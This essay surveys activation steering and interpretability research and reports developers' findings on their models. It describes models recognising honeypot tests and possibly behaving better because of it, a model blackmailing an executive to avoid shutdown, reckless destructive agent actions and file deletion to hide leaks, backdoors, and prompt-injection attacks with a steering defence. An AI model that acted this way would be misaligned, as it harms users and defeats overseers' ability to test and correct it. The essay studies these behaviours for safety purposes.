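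Questionnaires have a related weakness. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models in the same way and at the same strength while they answered questions about their appetite for risk and while they performed risky tasks. Across nine ways of making the steering vectors, the directions that controlled what a model reported about itself were largely separate from those that controlled what it did. A developer who steers a model until it describes itself as candid may therefore have changed what it says about itself without changing how it behaves.

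### An edit that passed harder tests

Steering may still work despite the failures so far. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) used it against indirect prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions hidden in a web page or file it reads. Russinovich computed a direction from pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the agent followed the embedded instruction. He kept the direction only if it met preset criteria for causing the change and preserving the model's abilities. The defence subtracts the direction at every token that comes from a tool, but not at the user's own tokens.

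Russinovich tested the defence on five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters. It cut the success rate of attacks that he had not used to build it from 21–100%, depending on the model, to 0–17%. The models kept 93% to 100% of their performance on ordinary tasks, but performance fell further when they had to reason about the steered text.

He also tested attacks that adapt to the defence. On the two models he examined most closely, the defence cut the success rate of such an attack from about 70% to roughly a quarter of that. Attackers who could compute gradients through the steering vector succeeded in at most 2 of 52 episodes. The defence was weaker when the attacker altered only the details of a legitimate tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, and resisted 13 of 18 of those attacks.

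This is stronger evidence than most steering studies offer, because the tests include several model families, unseen attacks, ordinary tasks and attackers who know about the edit. Russinovich also had a narrower problem than a developer working on flattery, because software can mark exactly which tokens came from a tool. The edit can therefore be strong on those tokens without being applied to any others.

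### Picking a winner from many variants

Vectors and small weight edits are so cheap that a developer can easily try too many of them. Suppose none of the 1,200 possible variants counted earlier has any effect, and each has a true accuracy of 50%. On a test with 100 questions, luck moves a score by about 5 points in either direction. The developer reports the best score:

| Variants tried | Best score expected on 100 questions | Best score expected on 500 questions |
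|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 59% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% |
| 1,200 | 66% | 57% |

The winner would fall back to 50% on new questions. The figures in the table are for variants whose scores are independent. Real variants give many of the same answers, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the developer can't work out how much smaller by looking at the winning score.

One of the weight edits described earlier raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score by 30 points during development but then slightly lowered it on unseen problems. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the ten-point gain from Syed's best mixture of his own edit and Astra's. That mixture was one of three, and picking the best of three equally good variants on 500 problems adds only about two points.

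The remedy is to choose the variant on one set of prompts and test it once on another, as Wu and colleagues did with the steering strength. The second set should also contain different kinds of prompts. If both sets consist of short questions in English, a variant that fails in long conversations can still pass.

A model may also be able to detect activation steering. A strong push can put activations into a state that never occurs otherwise, as a strength of −3 did in the invented flattery example. If a probe could recognise that state, later layers could in principle use the same information. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test might then treat the push as a clue that it is being tested. This matters most when developers steer only during tests, because users never interact with the steered model. An edit to the weights avoids this mismatch because it is present in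 both tests and use. None of these steering studies measures how often models detect the steering.

### Why pre-training edits are harder to judge

A developer who edits pre-training has less opportunity to select a variant that scored well by chance, because nobody trains 1,200 base models to pick the best. The comparison instead suffers from too few runs.

An edited model and its original share every weight that the edit didn't touch, so any difference between them comes from the edit. Two pre-training runs, however, give somewhat different models if their random seeds differ, even with an identical recipe. Suppose the scores of such models have a standard deviation of 2 points on a test. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and a gap of 4 points or more would appear by chance about one time in six. Repeating the runs with different seeds would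 show whether a gap is more than chance, but that is often too expensive, as it was for Tice and colleagues. Fine-tuning depends on the seed too, but a developer can usually afford to run it several times.

Later training can also change the effect of a pre-training edit, so tests run before it can mislead. For example, it reversed the effect of Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AI. Edits made during fine-tuning face the same problem if reinforcement learning follows. Zhang showed that a backdoor almost invisible after fine-tuning can become common during reinforcement learning. When language models audited the results for this backdoor, only 4.5% of what they flagged was correct.

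A developer comparing an edit in pre-training with one in post-training would have to put both models through the same later training, repeat the runs, and give both the same written tests. Judges that misread replies distort the results for either stage, as do questionnaires that don't predict behaviour.

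## What AI developers report from their own models

Outsiders can't read or change the activations of a commercial model such as Claude, so most experiments have used open models. What is known about editing commercial models comes from their developers, mostly through system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. These accounts concern real, full-sized models, but the developer chooses the experiments, decides which to publish, and seldom releases enough for others to repeat them.

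### A model that recognised its tests

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model behaved almost perfectly on tests of misconduct, but its outputs repeatedly mentioned that the situations looked like tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained its low deception rate.

One test consisted of 100 "honeypots", invented situations that tempt an AI agent to do something wrong. In one, the agent has been giving its employer's trade secrets to students. It learns that a scan may expose this, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the situations, but it mentioned a test in over 80% of its replies.

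That leaves fewer than 20 replies without such a remark. Those are the replies that matter if the model behaves worse when it treats a situation as real. Even with no misconduct in 20 replies, the true rate could be up to about 14%.

Anthropic first looked for what had changed during post-training by fitting an SAE to the model's middle layer and comparing an early snapshot with the final version. Features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity rose most on the misconduct tests, while activity on ordinary documents hardly changed. The tests closely resembled situations used in training, which may be how the model came to recognise them.

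The researchers also exaggerated the difference between models, using a method from Goodfire called logit diff amplification. For every possible next token, it computes

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score).

If a token's probability was 0.1% in the old model and 1% in the new one, α = 1 raises it to about 9%, provided the other tokens keep their relative scores. Amplifying the change from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests more often and earlier in its replies. It also made the model blunter with users who stated false facts. Anthropic suspects that measures against sycophancy could cause rudeness if taken too far.

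### Steering the awareness away

The researchers steered against 14 vectors to find out whether the good behaviour depended on recognising tests. Ten were SAE features, such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four each came from a single pair of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The researchers subtracted the vectors at every token, adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect without making the text incoherent, and discarded garbled replies.

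| Test | Replies mentioning a test, no steering | Misconduct, no steering | Misconduct, steered | Misconduct by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Every vector made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but only some led to misconduct, usually in 1% to 5% of cases. Ten random SAE features had a smaller effect on these mentions and caused no misconduct. The random features are a good control for the other SAE features, which had the same length, but a weaker one for the four vectors made from prompts, whose lengths varied.

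The 8–9% figure is also the highest of 14 results. If every vector had a true rate of 4% and the results were independent, the highest would still reach 8% or more about half the time.

Steering affected an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 more than the final model. It removed nearly all of the snapshot's remarks about being tested and sometimes raised its misconduct above Sonnet 4's rate. Training had therefore probably also improved the final model in ways that don't depend on awareness of being tested. In longer conversations run by an AI auditor, steering with at least two of the vectors increased several kinds of bad behaviour. This was mostly compliance with harmful instructions, and the model did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

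Anthropic released the model without steering, so the steered model's rate of misconduct would be an estimate of what users will encounter only if steering removed the recognition of tests and changed nothing else. In the trade secrets case, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual even for a misbehaving model. Anthropic's researchers thought that steering might have damaged its reasoning. They also couldn't rule out that some vectors mixed test awareness with ethical caution, although the prompts used to create four of the vectors don't mention good or bad conduct.

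Evidence from the unsteered model is weaker still. The researchers took 1,000 replies from the earlier snapshot and checked whether four of the features predicted misconduct among replies that didn't mention a test. The features predicted it only slightly better than chance.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, describes the experiment as revealing misconduct by Sonnet 4.5 at a rate of roughly 8%. That rate is the worst result from a set of edited variants, but the essay attributes it to the original model. The essay also describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic prefers a less sinister explanation, in which recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does support the narrower conclusion that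 part of the model's good behaviour on the honeypots depended on a representation of being in a test, which Anthropic could not have established from the replies alone.

Later Claude models also show awareness of being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how natural language autoencoders helped them find cases in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 where the model had recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

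### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have also found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. Each direction is active when a character in a text shows the emotion or when a user describes a situation that would call for it. This does not establish whether the model feels anything.

These emotion vectors affect the model's choices. Anthropic had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. Adding a vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read an option strengthened its preference for that option. In another test, the model played an AI email assistant that learned it was about to be shut down and found compromising information about the executive responsible. According to The Decoder, the model blackmailed the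 executive in 22% of cases. Adding more of the "despair" vector raised the rate, and adding more of the "calm" vector lowered it.

A later experiment gave almost the opposite result for calm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, covers destructive actions by an agent working on a task. According to hugobowne's summary of the findings in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, vectors for peaceful and relaxed states made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for frustration and paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer.

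The two results come from different models and kinds of misconduct, so they don't contradict each other. Perhaps desperation motivates blackmail, while destructive actions more often come from carelessness, which a relaxed model is more prone to. But a developer who turned up "calm" as a general safety measure could reduce one kind of misconduct while increasing another.

Amplifying the frustration vector in the released model would be a strange way to reduce recklessness. The extra deliberation uses tokens, and the vector might change the model's tone or its willingness to take on harmless tasks. There is also a moral objection, because if amplifying the vector made the model experience anything like a negative emotion, the developer would be causing it in every conversation. Anthropic says in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that it is deeply uncertain about the moral status of its models, and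 that uncertainty is a stronger reason to avoid permanent steering than to avoid a short experiment. If deliberation is what prevents the damage, a developer can prompt or train the model to deliberate without amplifying frustration.

Anthropic's own proposal is milder. According to The Decoder, a monitor would detect spikes in vectors such as desperation and raise an alarm before the model does harm. Such monitors may have a signal to detect. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes acts recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive while it carries them out. Monitoring does not change the model, so it avoids the side effects of steering, but someone still has to decide what to do after an alarm.

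### Steering vectors in a product

The clearest public statement that a large developer might steer a model in customers' conversations dates from June 2026. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced a safeguard against requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing accelerator chips or building pre-training pipelines. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the system card, which lists "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as example methods. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

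The secrecy caused an outcry from critics who felt, as Fortune (2026) put it, that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. In a statement to *Wired*, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The reversal took less than 48 hours, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and requests that trigger the safeguard now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

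The passage only lists possible methods, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic ever used a steering vector on a customer's request. It also gives no steering strengths or measurements of side effects. Anthropic had the unusual aim of making answers worse, which almost any sufficiently strong vector will do. Making a model more candid without making it contradict true statements is much harder, so the case is little evidence of whether steering is ready for that.

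### Production training

No company with a leading model appears to have said publicly that it trained a released model using steering vectors, rewards from a probe, or gradients filtered by feature. Preventative steering, Goodfire's work on hallucinations and Guide Labs' Steerling-8B are research results or demonstrations.

The lack of reports from developers is only weak evidence that none of them train on internal signals. Developers keep most of their training methods secret, and one who trained on these signals would have to answer the objection that doing so makes them unreliable for checking the model.

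Developers can also use interpretability to guide training without using any vectors in the training run. Anthropic recommends making audits of a model's internals a standard part of testing before release, and wants to use the results to improve its tests. If developers learn from an SAE feature that a model treats honeypots as fiction, they can write more realistic ones for the next training run. As in the expert-guided edits, a person names a concept and changes what the model learns, but here they do it with ordinary training data.

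### What the research groups want from interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is concentrating on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

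AI developers study their models' internal representations partly because the models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's models have also attacked real computer systems during tests, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

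Lindsey wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. This is closer to Bhalla and colleagues' audit of the Dolci preference data, in which they predicted what a model would learn from the dataset, than to adding vectors during training.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) cited the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as an example of useful work. The team now picks a concrete task that stands in for a larger safety goal, tries simple methods first (prompting, steering, probes, reading the model's reasoning), and develops something more complicated only if these fail. It does less research on SAEs than before, though it still considers them good for discovering things nobody was looking for. When researchers already know what they want to study, the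 team recommends building a dataset for it.

Google DeepMind expects less from interpretability during training than Goodfire does. Its researchers note that ordinary fine-tuning or better data is often enough, and they think working with internals is most useful where suitable data are hard to make. Test awareness is one example, because a model may recognise any constructed scenario as artificial. But they also consider the approach well suited to stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data, which preventative steering and concept ablation try to do. They are sceptical about building interpretable models from scratch and see no sign that the overhead will become low enough for the largest models. Guide Labs has since reported a low overhead, but on much smaller models.

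Goodfire is the most ambitious about training, since McGrath's argument for targeted edits in post-training also supports the company's methods. It has a commercial interest in favourable results, which is a reason to want outside researchers to replicate its work on hallucinations. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Such talks show that OpenAI sees possible value in Goodfire, but not that OpenAI has trained a model with such methods.
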